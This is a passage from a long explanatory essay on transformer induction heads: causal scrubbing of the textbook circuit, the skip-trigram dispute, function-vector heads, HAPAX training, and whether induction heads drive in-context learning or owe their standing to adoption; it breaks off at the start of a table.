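- The key at "ley" depends only on the previous-token head, which copies the preceding token whatever the rest of the text contains. This recovered 79 per cent.
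- The value at "ley" depends only on the token "ley". This recovered 90 per cent.

Together, the three claims recovered 35 per cent. Redwood then relaxed the hypothesis in several steps:

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the typical output of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
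| Leave the most important first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplify the heads that attend to repeated tokens | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Allow exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which predictably changes that token's representation before the induction head reads it. Redwood's first refinement let the induction heads use these changes, but took the first-layer attention patterns from unrelated texts so that the changes reflected only the first-layer heads' typical behaviour.

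The second refinement allows longer matches, as Scherlis had found, by adding the two tokens before the current one.

The third concerns first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in one passage, such a head also attended to all the earlier ones. In the first layer, the copies supply the same information, so attending to them has much the same effect as attending to the current token. But an attention pattern taken from another text would point to the wrong words. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head intact recovered 91 per cent but made the hypothesis less specific about what they do.

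Redwood therefore tested the more precise claim that the heads attending to repeated tokens act as if they attended only to the current token. The result was 86 per cent, partly because this version went back to the cruder treatment of the previous-token head. In an appendix, the researchers allowed for places where that head often attends elsewhere, such as after "a" or "an" and at full stops. This gave 89 per cent, the figure in the report's introduction.

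In every row, the combined figure is close to the product of the other three. For the textbook circuit, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. The low combined figure therefore seems to come from three partial errors compounding, the largest of which is in the claim about the query.

### How wrong is the textbook circuit?

The result did not surprise the people who had described the circuit. Redwood asked some of the researchers behind the 2022 paper to guess the share that the textbook version would recover, and their guesses were roughly right. They knew that this version was a simplification, which is less obvious to someone who learns the circuit from a diagram.

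The 35 per cent is also easy to misread, because causal scrubbing replaces the information that a hypothesis omits with misleading information from another text, which can do more damage than leaving it out. The first refinement raised the total from 35 to 62 per cent without adding a step to the algorithm, which suggests that much of the shortfall came from how the model represents tokens. The longer matches are a more substantial correction, because they change what the head searches for.

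Alexandre Variengien, who had spent six months doing interpretability research at Redwood, thought the two-head circuit was probably the best short description of these heads. But in *Some common confusion about induction heads*, he was unsure whether it was mostly true with details missing or covered only a small part of what the heads do.

Chris Olah objected on LessWrong when critics cited the scrubbing results against the framework paper. He pointed out that the paper had called the two-head circuit the "minimal" way to build an induction head and had also described longer matches. He compared the refinements to learning that a supposed golden-retriever detector responds to floppy ears on several breeds, which means the first description was wrong but the detector still has a single function. The critic he was answering agreed that the scrubbing results did not settle whether induction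 heads also do unrelated things.

Olah's own evidence that most induction heads mainly do induction came from an informal look at their behaviour on many randomly chosen texts.

Another difficulty is the choice of test passages. Olah worried that an explanation can look convincing on a narrow set of texts and fail on others. In Anthropic's early days, he had studied how models do arithmetic by giving them only arithmetic problems. His explanation failed on ordinary training data, where the same components often did mainly other things. Redwood's passages were much more varied, but the researchers had selected their final tokens to suit induction. When they measured the loss on all tokens, their hypotheses recovered less.

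### Does it copy every token equally well?

The textbook algorithm works for any pair of tokens, but a real model has limited room to represent them. One of Nanda's two-layer models has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but its residual stream has 256 dimensions and each head works with only 32. At "ley", the stream has to hold both "ley" and a record that "urs" came before it. The induction head must then pass enough information through its 32 dimensions to distinguish "ley" from every other token.

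A test of this model used random sequences in which token B followed token A, and then A appeared again at the end. The comparison sequences contained the same tokens in shuffled order, with only the final A left in place. Induction strength is the difference in the log odds of B:

S = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[p′ / (1 − p′)]

Here p is the probability of B after the original sequence, and p′ is its probability after the shuffled one. Induction strength was fairly high for almost all of the 10,000 tokens tested but varied greatly between them. Tokens with vectors similar to B's also became more likely, with an induction strength roughly halfway between B's and that of random tokens.

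Halving S still makes a large difference in probability. If S were 6 for B and 3 for a similar token, the odds of B would rise about 400-fold and those of the similar token about 20-fold. So the model does copy nearly any token, as newcomers learn, but it copies some much more strongly than others and also raises the odds of similar tokens.

### When there are several matches

The textbook example has only one earlier "urs". Suppose instead that "urs" has appeared three times, twice in "Dursley" and once in "nursery". If an induction head matches only on "urs" and all three matches are equally good, softmax gives them equal weight. The head then copies a mixture of two parts "ley" and one part "ery".

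In theoretical work, researchers describe this as a conditional k-gram model, where k is the number of tokens that have to match:

P(next token is b) = (times the last k tokens were followed by b) / (times the last k tokens appeared earlier)

With k = 1, the probability of "ley" is two thirds. With k = 2, the head matches "D" followed by "urs", which occurs only in "Dursley", so the probability is 1. Longer matches therefore help the head choose between successors as well as find them.

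Real heads don't weigh all matches equally. The blog post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* describes a head in a two-layer attention-only model that slightly favours later matches. This bias did not seem to depend on the model's position vectors or on any particular first-layer head.

The model may get position information from the rule that tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a token at position 10 puts a tenth of its attention on the first token, while a token at position 100 puts only a hundredth there. Later layers could use this difference to estimate a token's position. This might also explain previous-token heads, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the preference for later matches.

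### GPT-2's other option

Redwood's model encodes position the same way as ARENA's practice model, so it too was unlikely to contain the position-based circuit. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, where heads can copy them, so it could contain that circuit, as Olsson and colleagues suspected.

To tell the two circuits apart, a researcher has to find out what the induction head's query contains. In the Dursley example, the query contains the token "urs" in the textbook circuit and the position of the earlier "urs" in the alternative.

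Many newer models, including Llama 2, use rotary encoding, which applies position information only when a head compares queries with keys. This rules out the usual form of the position-based circuit. So GPT-2, where many beginners first find an induction head, may be a poor guide to how these heads work in newer models.

The textbook picture of one previous-token head feeding one induction head also oversimplifies training. In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on synthetic data and held chosen activations fixed throughout training to see how the rest of the circuit developed. Several induction heads formed in the same model, and their effects added together. The paper traces the sudden drop in loss to three smaller circuits that interact. This fits the basic mechanism, since a label for the previous token does not help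 induction until a later head can search for it.

### One name for two things

In early 2023, Variengien and another AI safety researcher, Lawrence Chan, each warned that people were confusing the mechanistic and behavioural definitions of induction heads. Both had met people who thought researchers understood the mechanism of these heads in large models.

According to Variengien, the mistake usually happens when a writer introduces induction heads as the two-head circuit, then adds that they may account for most in-context learning in large models. The first statement is about a mechanism in small models, and the second is about heads that researchers identified by their behaviour. Variengien noted that the Anthropic papers themselves do not claim to know the mechanism in large models.

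Chan thought both kinds of definition were useful. Behavioural definitions are easier to check, and they still work when the theory is wrong. For example, people could recognise fire by its heat and light even when they thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston. A correct mechanistic definition justifies predictions that a high induction score does not, such as how a head will respond to unfamiliar text or what will happen when researchers remove another component.

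Variengien also doubted that random tokens reveal what a head normally does. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so a head that does something more complicated in ordinary text might fall back on induction because nothing else is useful. His example was the GPT-2 small circuit that predicts whether John or Mary should receive the milk. Four of its heads are in the top 10 per cent on both induction and copying scores, but only two of them copy the correct name to the output. The other two help steer those heads away from the repeated name.

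Conversely, some heads with low induction scores depend heavily on distant text. Replying to a reader, Variengien described an experiment from Redwood's REMIX programme that found such heads in GPT-2 small by replacing the distant part of the text each head received. The researchers did not know whether these heads were doing a kind of induction that random tokens fail to trigger or something else.

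Later work has explained some of the heads that attend to the right token but lower its logit. In a reading list for newcomers, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (July 2024), Nanda describes research on head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. When earlier layers are about to predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the previous occurrence and makes the prediction less likely. An experiment that kept only this behaviour preserved about 77 per cent of the head's effect. Nanda regards the earlier "anti-induction" heads as examples of the same algorithm.

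There is better evidence that high-scoring heads in larger models copy exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that when researchers removed the 32 strongest token-copying heads from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the model often paraphrased passages it was asked to reproduce, for example writing "times" instead of "cases". It could still copy the meaning, apparently by another route. The result supports the behavioural account of these heads, but it does not show that they use the two-head circuit. It also makes it less likely that the same heads do all the looser copying that Olsson and colleagues attributed to induction heads.

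### The dispute over skip-trigrams

The usual lesson's contrast between induction heads and one-layer models is also too simple. Elhage and colleagues described one-layer attention-only models as collections of word-pair and skip-trigram tables that researchers can read directly from the weights. In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research showed that this description is not strictly true.

His counterexample needs only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads the first three letters and predicts the fourth. Knowing just one of the first two letters doesn't help, because each appears once with T and once with F.

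Skip-trigrams cannot solve this task. Each earlier letter adds a fixed amount to the score for T over F, whatever the other letters are. Call these amounts a, b, c and d, and let q be the contribution of Q. The right answers require:

- a + c + q > 0 and b + d + q > 0
- a + d + q < 0 and b + c + q < 0

Adding the first pair gives a + b + c + d + 2q > 0. Adding the second pair gives a + b + c + d + 2q < 0, which is a contradiction.

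A single layer with two heads can do it. If there is a B, the first head attends to it and contributes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D, raising T for C and F for D. The second head does the same with A in place of B, but raises F for C and T for D. This works because a head's attention weights add up to one, so when one letter takes nearly all the attention, the others have almost no effect.

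Olah replied that he thought of this as skip-trigrams competing for attention, as one protein can block another by binding more strongly. He said the paper had not meant to claim that skip-trigrams never interact, but admitted he had not realised that competition could produce this behaviour. He planned to have the paper link to the example. The two sides seem to agree about the mathematics, but a newcomer who takes the original wording literally will think one-layer models are simpler than they are.

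The case for a two-layer induction circuit still holds, because Sanford and colleagues' proof covers one-layer transformers in general, including those whose heads use this kind of competition.

### An exchange under Nanda's reading list

The skip-trigram claim came up again in the comments on Nanda's reading list, where a critic wrote that it was wrong and that many people took the induction-head hypothesis to be "much stronger than evidence supports". The critic was probably Shlegeris, since the 2024 list credits a caveat about the framework paper to "Buck".

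Nanda called this a fair point and agreed to add it. He said he recommended the paper mainly for its concepts, even though it somewhat overclaimed about tiny attention-only models. He thought the strict induction head was still a good example of an algorithm that attention can carry out, even if it did not fully match the trained model. The critic agreed that the idealized algorithm was worth studying, but replied that it "isn't much of what those heads are actually doing".

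That is a fair reading of the 35 per cent unless it means that the heads mostly do something other than match and copy, because Redwood's more detailed hypotheses kept those steps and recovered 86 to 91 per cent. In his 2024 list, Nanda still puts the framework paper first and tells newcomers to study closely how the circuit works, but he cautions that the paper somewhat overstates how fully researchers can understand such small models.

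## Do induction heads drive in-context learning in large models?

Induction heads are essential when a language model has to copy or continue a pattern from its prompt, even in models with billions of parameters. They matter much less for few-shot tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt, such as naming the capital of a country not among the examples. Other attention heads contribute more to these tasks, and models can learn to do these tasks even when training gives little reward for copying.

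Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence about large models as only medium, and it included no ablations. Other researchers have since run ablations, mostly in models with up to 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Evidence in favour of induction heads

Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova published the best-known supporting result in 2024. They removed a small fraction of the heads with the highest induction scores and tested how much the model still gained from worked examples. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) reports that the gain shrank by up to about 32 per cent on abstract pattern tasks and also shrank on ordinary language tasks. Hritik Bansal and colleagues had reported in 2023, in a case study of a 66-billion-parameter model, that removing induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy.

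Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, found a larger effect on a harder kind of copying. They tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on sequences in which the same random tokens kept returning in different orders. For example, a sequence might consist of the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", shuffled and repeated many times. Within the second chunk, "c" is followed by "a", but within the third it is followed by "b", so a head that attends equally to everything that has followed "c" cannot predict which comes next. In the hardest sequences, the chunks also recurred in fixed groups.

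All three models learned to predict these sequences from the prompt. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance. The largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect, so general damage to the network does not explain the result.

Some induction heads in later layers had learned to attend to the token from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers attended to all the candidates alike. The researchers found the same difference with an English passage they wrote about the Alamo in San Antonio and a bridge in San Francisco. The passage then returned to the Alamo and broke off after "San". A late head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended to both about equally.

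These results support the 2022 proposal that induction heads can do more than match a single token. But the correct next token had always appeared earlier in the sequence, so the experiment tests flexible copying.

The same is true of the most complete account of a small model. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) gave a simplified two-layer transformer a list of labeled items and asked for the label of one of them. They proved that, under idealized conditions, the changes made by training can be described by only 19 numbers, however large the model is. In practice, only three of these numbers grew large, and together they formed an induction head. When the researchers let training change only those three, the loss fell in almost the same way, and slightly sooner. The induction head explains the whole improvement on this task,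 which consists of looking up a label in the prompt.

### Function-vector heads

Worked examples show a rule as well as answers. To continue "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" with "slow", the model has to recognise that the task is to name opposites.

In 2023, two research groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, found that models form a compact representation of such a rule. When a researcher adds this representation, called a function vector, to the model's activity on another prompt, the model performs the task even if that prompt contains no useful examples. The attention heads that carry the vector are called function-vector heads.

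For *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head in three steps:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt might read "hot: small, big: cold, fast:".
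3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and record how much more likely the right answer becomes.

function-vector score = P(right answer, head's output replaced) − P(right answer, head left alone)

A head gets a high score if its usual output on correct prompts helps the model do the task when the examples have been shuffled and no longer show it. In most of the models, adding the combined output of the top 2 per cent of heads restored most of the accuracy lost to the shuffling. The exception was Pythia 2.8B, an open model.

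Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent for both induction score and function-vector score, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. Function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly later layers.

### Ablation with exclusion

The top induction heads and the top function-vector heads barely overlap, but the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score. If a researcher removes the 100 heads with the highest induction scores from a model with 1,000 heads, they will therefore also remove many function-vector heads. If few-shot accuracy then drops, either kind of head could be responsible.

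Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this using what they call ablation with exclusion. When they removed heads in order of induction score, they skipped any head in the top 2 per cent for function vectors and took the next one on the list. When they removed function-vector heads, they skipped the top induction heads in the same way. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and tested the model on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt.

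When they did not exclude heads that counted as both induction and function-vector heads, they reproduced the earlier finding. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. As they removed more heads, the accuracy curves for induction and function-vector heads converged, as one would expect if the two sets of removed heads increasingly overlapped.

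With exclusion, most of the effect of removing induction heads disappeared. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing them hurt few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two kinds of head widened as models grew. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

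Crosbie and Shutova did not control for this overlap, so their result may be partly due to the loss of function-vector heads. Copying may also have helped more on their abstract patterns than on Yin and Steinhardt's tasks.

Exclusion leaves intact the heads that score highly on both measures, so it cannot show whether the induction behaviour of those heads helps with few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt considered whether function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. They thought this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still reduced accuracy substantially.

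The researchers preferred another explanation, that induction heads may help a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They based this on snapshots from the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads formed, which fits this idea, but the snapshots cannot show that the later heads needed the earlier ones.

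### Training a model with little reason to copy

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested the stepping-stone idea with HAPAX, a training method that gives the model no credit for predicting a token that an induction head could have copied.

The rule looks at pairs of neighbouring tokens. If a token and the one before it have already occurred together in the text, the token does not count towards the loss. In "Mr Dursley and Mrs Dursley", the second "D" counts, because "Mrs" and "D" have not occurred together before. The second "urs" and the second "ley" do not count. If U is the set of positions that count, the training loss is:

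loss = −(1/|U|) × Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens), summed over the positions t in U

The researchers trained a HAPAX model and an ordinary model, each with 1 billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The rule excluded 31.7 per cent of those tokens.

They had first tried to suppress induction heads directly, but both attempts failed. When they penalized the attention pattern that defines the induction score, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead, which shows that a model can have low induction scores and still copy. When they reset every head whose score passed 0.3, a smaller model developed three times as many induction heads as usual.

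HAPAX did reduce copying. The finished model was 66 per cent less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating a random sequence. As a control, the researchers trained another model for 5,000 steps while ignoring the same number of tokens, chosen at random. At that stage it repeated random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, against 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for HAPAX. Copying therefore fell because of which tokens HAPAX ignored, not how many.

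Next, they gave the models 34 tasks that require an answer other than a copied one, with five examples per prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often turns up among the examples anyway. The researchers therefore ran a second version that kept it out. In the 2026 revision of the paper, the average accuracies were:

| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
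|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering from a passage (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

HAPAX was almost level with the ordinary model in the standard version and ahead, by 22.1 to 15.1 per cent, when the answer was kept out of the examples. But that lead overstates its advantage. In the sentiment task, which asks whether a passage is positive or negative, keeping out the right answer means that all five examples show the wrong one. The ordinary model's accuracy on this task fell from 64.6 to 2.7 per cent, presumably because it kept repeating the label it had been shown. The second version therefore removes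 the benefit of copying and also makes copying lower a model's score.

Tasks whose answers rarely repeat give a fairer comparison. HAPAX converted verbs to the past tense with 78.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 55.3 per cent for the ordinary model, and also did better on plurals and capital cities. These results were the same or nearly the same in both versions of the test.

HAPAX usually did much worse than the ordinary model on tasks whose answers are in the prompt. Its accuracy at picking the first of three listed words was 19.1 per cent, against the ordinary model's 94.9 per cent.

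When the prompt did not contain the answer, the two models began to improve on the 34 tasks at similar points in training. HAPAX also developed function-vector heads, and removing them lowered its few-shot accuracy. This is good evidence against the strong version of the stepping-stone idea, in which few-shot learning can't begin until many induction heads suddenly form.

The HAPAX result is weaker evidence about models with no induction heads, because HAPAX still had one head whose induction score passed 0.8 at some point in training, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. A stricter version, which also ignored repetitions of similar tokens, reduced random copying by 89 per cent but scored only 10.9 per cent on the 34 tasks in the standard test. That version ignored more than half of the training tokens, so the researchers could not tell whether the low score came from the loss of copying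 or of other useful material.

The main comparison also used only one random seed, and accuracy was low on many tasks, especially translation. Two more pairs of models, trained with other seeds on different hardware, showed similar trends. A pair with 2.8 billion parameters did too, with HAPAX scoring 25.2 per cent in the standard test and the ordinary model 23.0 per cent. Few-shot abilities that appear only in larger or more thoroughly trained models could still develop differently.

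HAPAX also doesn't show which heads an ordinary model uses, since a network may come to depend on a mechanism it could have done without. When Şahin and colleagues removed just the two strongest previous-token heads from each model, the ordinary model's accuracy fell almost to zero, while HAPAX's fell less. Heads other than induction heads can also use a record of the previous token, so the previous-token heads in the textbook circuit may matter more for few-shot learning than the induction heads.

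### What the token-loss difference measures

The original case for induction heads relied on token-loss difference, and the evidence for them is stronger on that measure. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In their smallest models, removing either kind of head had no more effect than removing random heads. This is surprising because Olsson and colleagues had found large effects in small models, but the two teams used different models and removed heads in different ways.

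HAPAX helps to explain why the measures disagree. The ordinary model's token-loss difference improved suddenly early in training, as it had in 2022, while HAPAX's got worse. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated token-loss difference using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. The ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared, and the two models had similar results. In the 2022 phase change, therefore, models seem mainly to have learned to copy, which improves token-loss difference a great deal because so much ordinary text repeats itself.

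In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) claim direct causal evidence for the original hypothesis that induction heads drive in-context learning. They estimated how much each training text contributed to the formation of induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential texts were highly repetitive and included computer markup and meaningless repeated strings.

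The researchers then retrained the models through the period when the heads form. Leaving out influential texts, which made up at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating those texts sped it up. Leaving out or duplicating randomly chosen texts had no such effect. The models' in-context learning score rose and fell with their induction scores.

This experiment shows that repetitive text causes induction heads to form earlier. It does not isolate the effect of the heads, because the researchers changed the data, which can affect the rest of the model too. Repetitive text could improve both scores separately, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible. Their in-context learning score is also a token-loss difference, comparing the loss at the 500th token with the average over the first 50. The result fits the view that induction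 heads improve that measure in small models, but it is not evidence about few-shot accuracy in large ones.

### Adding induction, or replacing it

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training that strengthens them might improve it. Sabry and Belz tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. For one group of models, they mixed snippets into ordinary text and gradually phased them out. Each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. A second group got snippets whose second half was reversed, and a third got both kinds. All models of the same size used the same amount of compute.

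The snippets made almost no difference on 14 standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2 per cent and the best of the others averaged 24.3 per cent. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, the snippets again made little difference at the two smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on natural text did best.

The paper concludes that stronger signs of induction do not guarantee better few-shot learning. Its evidence comes mainly from the two smaller model sizes, where the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had both higher early peaks in induction score and better few-shot results, so that comparison does not count against a link between induction and few-shot learning.

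Sabry and Belz also removed the top induction heads from each layer and measured the change in accuracy on the 19 tasks:

| Parameters | Training | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | natural text | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13 billion | with repeated snippets | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | natural text | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5 billion | with repeated snippets | −10.3% | +3.8% |
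| 1 billion | natural text | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1 billion | with repeated snippets | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads in every row, which appears to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. But Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from removal, and some of their tasks involve choosing a word from a list in the prompt, which is a form of copying. The figures for the smallest model may also be noisy, since removing random heads produced a gain of 17 per cent.

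Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, took the opposite approach and gave the model another way to copy. Next to the usual output layer, they added a component that points to an earlier position in the text and proposes the token there. The model mixes the two predictions:

p(next token) = (1 − λ) × p_usual + λ × p_copy

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the model relies on copying at that point. The model learns to set λ through ordinary training, with no explicit signal for when to copy.

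In a test with 64 random tokens repeated once, the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the new component had 4 induction heads, against 13 to 15 in the standard models. The models with fewer induction heads nevertheless copied better and scored higher on the few-shot part of LongBench, a set of tests with long prompts. In the version with full attention, the few-shot score rose from 20.7 to 28.3.

Few-shot results can therefore improve while the number of induction heads falls, if another component does the copying. The experiment cannot separate few-shot learning from copying, because the new component makes copying easier. It does show that even for copying, induction heads are one solution among several, and that standard models learn them because they have no dedicated copying component.

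### Copying meanings

Olsson and colleagues expected induction heads in large models to match and copy meanings as well as exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports "concept induction heads" that copy meanings in four open models, but they are largely separate from the heads that copy tokens.

To find heads that copy whole words, the researchers used words that span several tokens, such as "cardinals", which one tokenizer splits into "card" and "inals". They copied a head's output into an unrelated text and checked which tokens became more likely. A head that copies single tokens should make only the next token more likely. If the head also makes the token after that more likely, it is probably carrying the whole word.

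After its token-copying heads were removed, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 quickly lost the ability to copy nonsense but held up better at tasks involving meaning. Without its concept heads, it got much worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy tokens. With either group removed, it could still copy ordinary English words, since it could copy them by their tokens or by their meaning.

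In another experiment, the researchers took the output of the concept heads while the model translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. When they inserted it into a prompt asking for a translation from Japanese into Chinese, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". The heads had evidently carried the word's meaning without tying it to a language.

This partly confirms the 2022 proposal, because attention heads do find a relevant earlier word and copy something more abstract than its tokens. Whether it supports the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning depends on how "induction head" is defined. The behavioural definition, which relies on random tokens, was not designed to find heads of this kind. These heads also do not seem to depend on exact copying, since Şahin and colleagues found that concept-head scores followed similar trends in HAPAX and in the ordinary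 model.

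## How much of the result's standing comes from adoption?

Adoption is a large part of why newcomers learn about induction heads so early, and probably part of why writers still call them a main mechanism of in-context learning. It has less to do with why people believe the heads exist and copy repeated text, because researchers keep finding them in new models.

### Three meanings of "foundational"

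A result can be foundational because people learn a method from it, because later research built on it, or because it established a claim others can rely on.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described the teaching role of worked problems in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In one sense of "paradigm", he explained in a 1969 postscript, the word means a concrete solution to a puzzle that people use as a model in place of explicit rules (quoted in Dallas Baptist University's *Overview & Questions on Thomas Kuhn's 1969 Postscript*). He called these solutions exemplars. Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms* includes among Kuhn's views that paradigms prepare students to join a scientific community, that they help to set its problems, and that nobody expects to test them.

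A learner who looks for an induction head practises saving activations, reading attention patterns and removing heads. These skills are useful whatever induction heads turn out to do in large models. Calling a teaching example "foundational" mostly means that it is widely used, provided that it is accurate enough to learn from.

Kuhn also pointed out that readers easily mistake a textbook's examples for the evidence behind a theory. He thought students accept theories "on the authority of teacher and text", and that textbooks include the examples because working through them is part of learning the trade. He did not blame the textbooks for this. The induction-head exercise differs a little from his account because learners collect their own evidence about a small model, though they still have to take the claim about large models on trust.

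The result has started a line of research. Muşat and colleagues later studied how long the heads take to form. In their simplified task, training time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling a long context roughly quadruples the training time. Aoyama and colleagues had found a delay of only about 30 per cent in ordinary language models, and the difference still needs explaining. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) extends the question to models that process speech.

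*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, traces a later method, gradient routing, back to the smeared-key experiment of 2022. Researchers use gradient routing to control which of a network's weights can learn a chosen concept, so that they can later find or switch off that part of the network. Both techniques change where a mechanism can form during training.

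Researchers may build on a result because it helps them or because it is already well known, so the usefulness of induction heads is hard to separate from their fame. A line of research also counts as successful even when its later papers contradict the first one.

Only evidence can settle whether the result established the larger hypothesis of 2022, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Four tests help to show how far belief in the hypothesis has depended on adoption: the order of events, the wording of later texts, a comparison with similar discoveries, and the response to contrary evidence.

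### Did teaching come before the evidence?

Anthropic published its first exercises in December 2021, and ARENA had made finding the heads compulsory by May 2023. Bansal and colleagues reported their ablations in a 66-billion-parameter model at about that time. Crosbie and Shutova's ablations followed in 2024, and the experiments that separated induction heads from function-vector heads came in 2025. Strong evidence about large models had not yet accumulated when the courses adopted the result, so it cannot be the reason they did.

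This is the firmest of the four tests because the dates are clear, but it is narrow in scope and does not show that the courses adopted the result too early. They teach a circuit in a two-layer model, and Anthropic had published evidence for that circuit together with the first exercises. Two outsiders had replicated parts of the work more than a year before ARENA's 2023 round.

Redwood's causal scrubbing results, which showed how much the textbook circuit leaves out, were also public by then. Teachers kept the simple version anyway. That is reasonable for a first lesson, but it means the exercise became standard for reasons other than the circuit passing the strictest available test.

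The dates also can't show that courses caused people to believe the larger hypothesis. The framework paper had already described induction heads as a central driver of in-context learning in models of every size, so a reader could have picked up the hypothesis there without taking a course.

### How a hypothesis can harden

A study from medicine shows how a claim can gain authority without gaining evidence. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. According to the belief, patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein that also builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and the protein then injures the muscles. Greenberg mapped the whole network of papers on the subject, 242 papers with 675 citations, and found three kinds of distortion:

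- Bias: authors tended not to cite papers that weakened or refuted the belief.
- Amplification: papers with no data on the question repeated the belief and spread it.
- Invention: among other things, authors turned a hypothesis into a fact merely by citing it as one.

Researchers sometimes used the same distortions in grant applications to justify their requests for money. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, reports a similar pattern in a network of 72 studies. Surgeons who believed in the operation cited one another heavily, while an article that questioned its effectiveness received only two citations.

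The larger claim about induction heads could plausibly come to be treated as established in this way. Olsson and colleagues presented it as a hypothesis and rated the evidence for it as strong only in small attention-only models, but a one-sentence summary of the paper can easily omit both qualifications.

### Ten later texts

Ten texts give a rough idea of how often that happens. Six are the complete results of one full-text arXiv search, limited to June 2025 onwards, for surveys and reviews that discuss induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning. They include Barez and colleagues' review and the study of speech models. Two others are *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length text. The remaining two are the papers by Muşat and colleagues and by Sabry and Belz.

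The other four texts come from outside the search. They are the two main critical papers, a Northeastern University course page from 2024, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper that mentions induction heads only in passing.

The table covers only the sentences where each text describes induction heads or reports the 2022 result, so a qualification elsewhere in the text does not count.

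| Text | Date | Role it gives induction heads | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demidov and Goswami | October 2024 | They contribute significantly to in-context learning | Mentions that the support varies between models |
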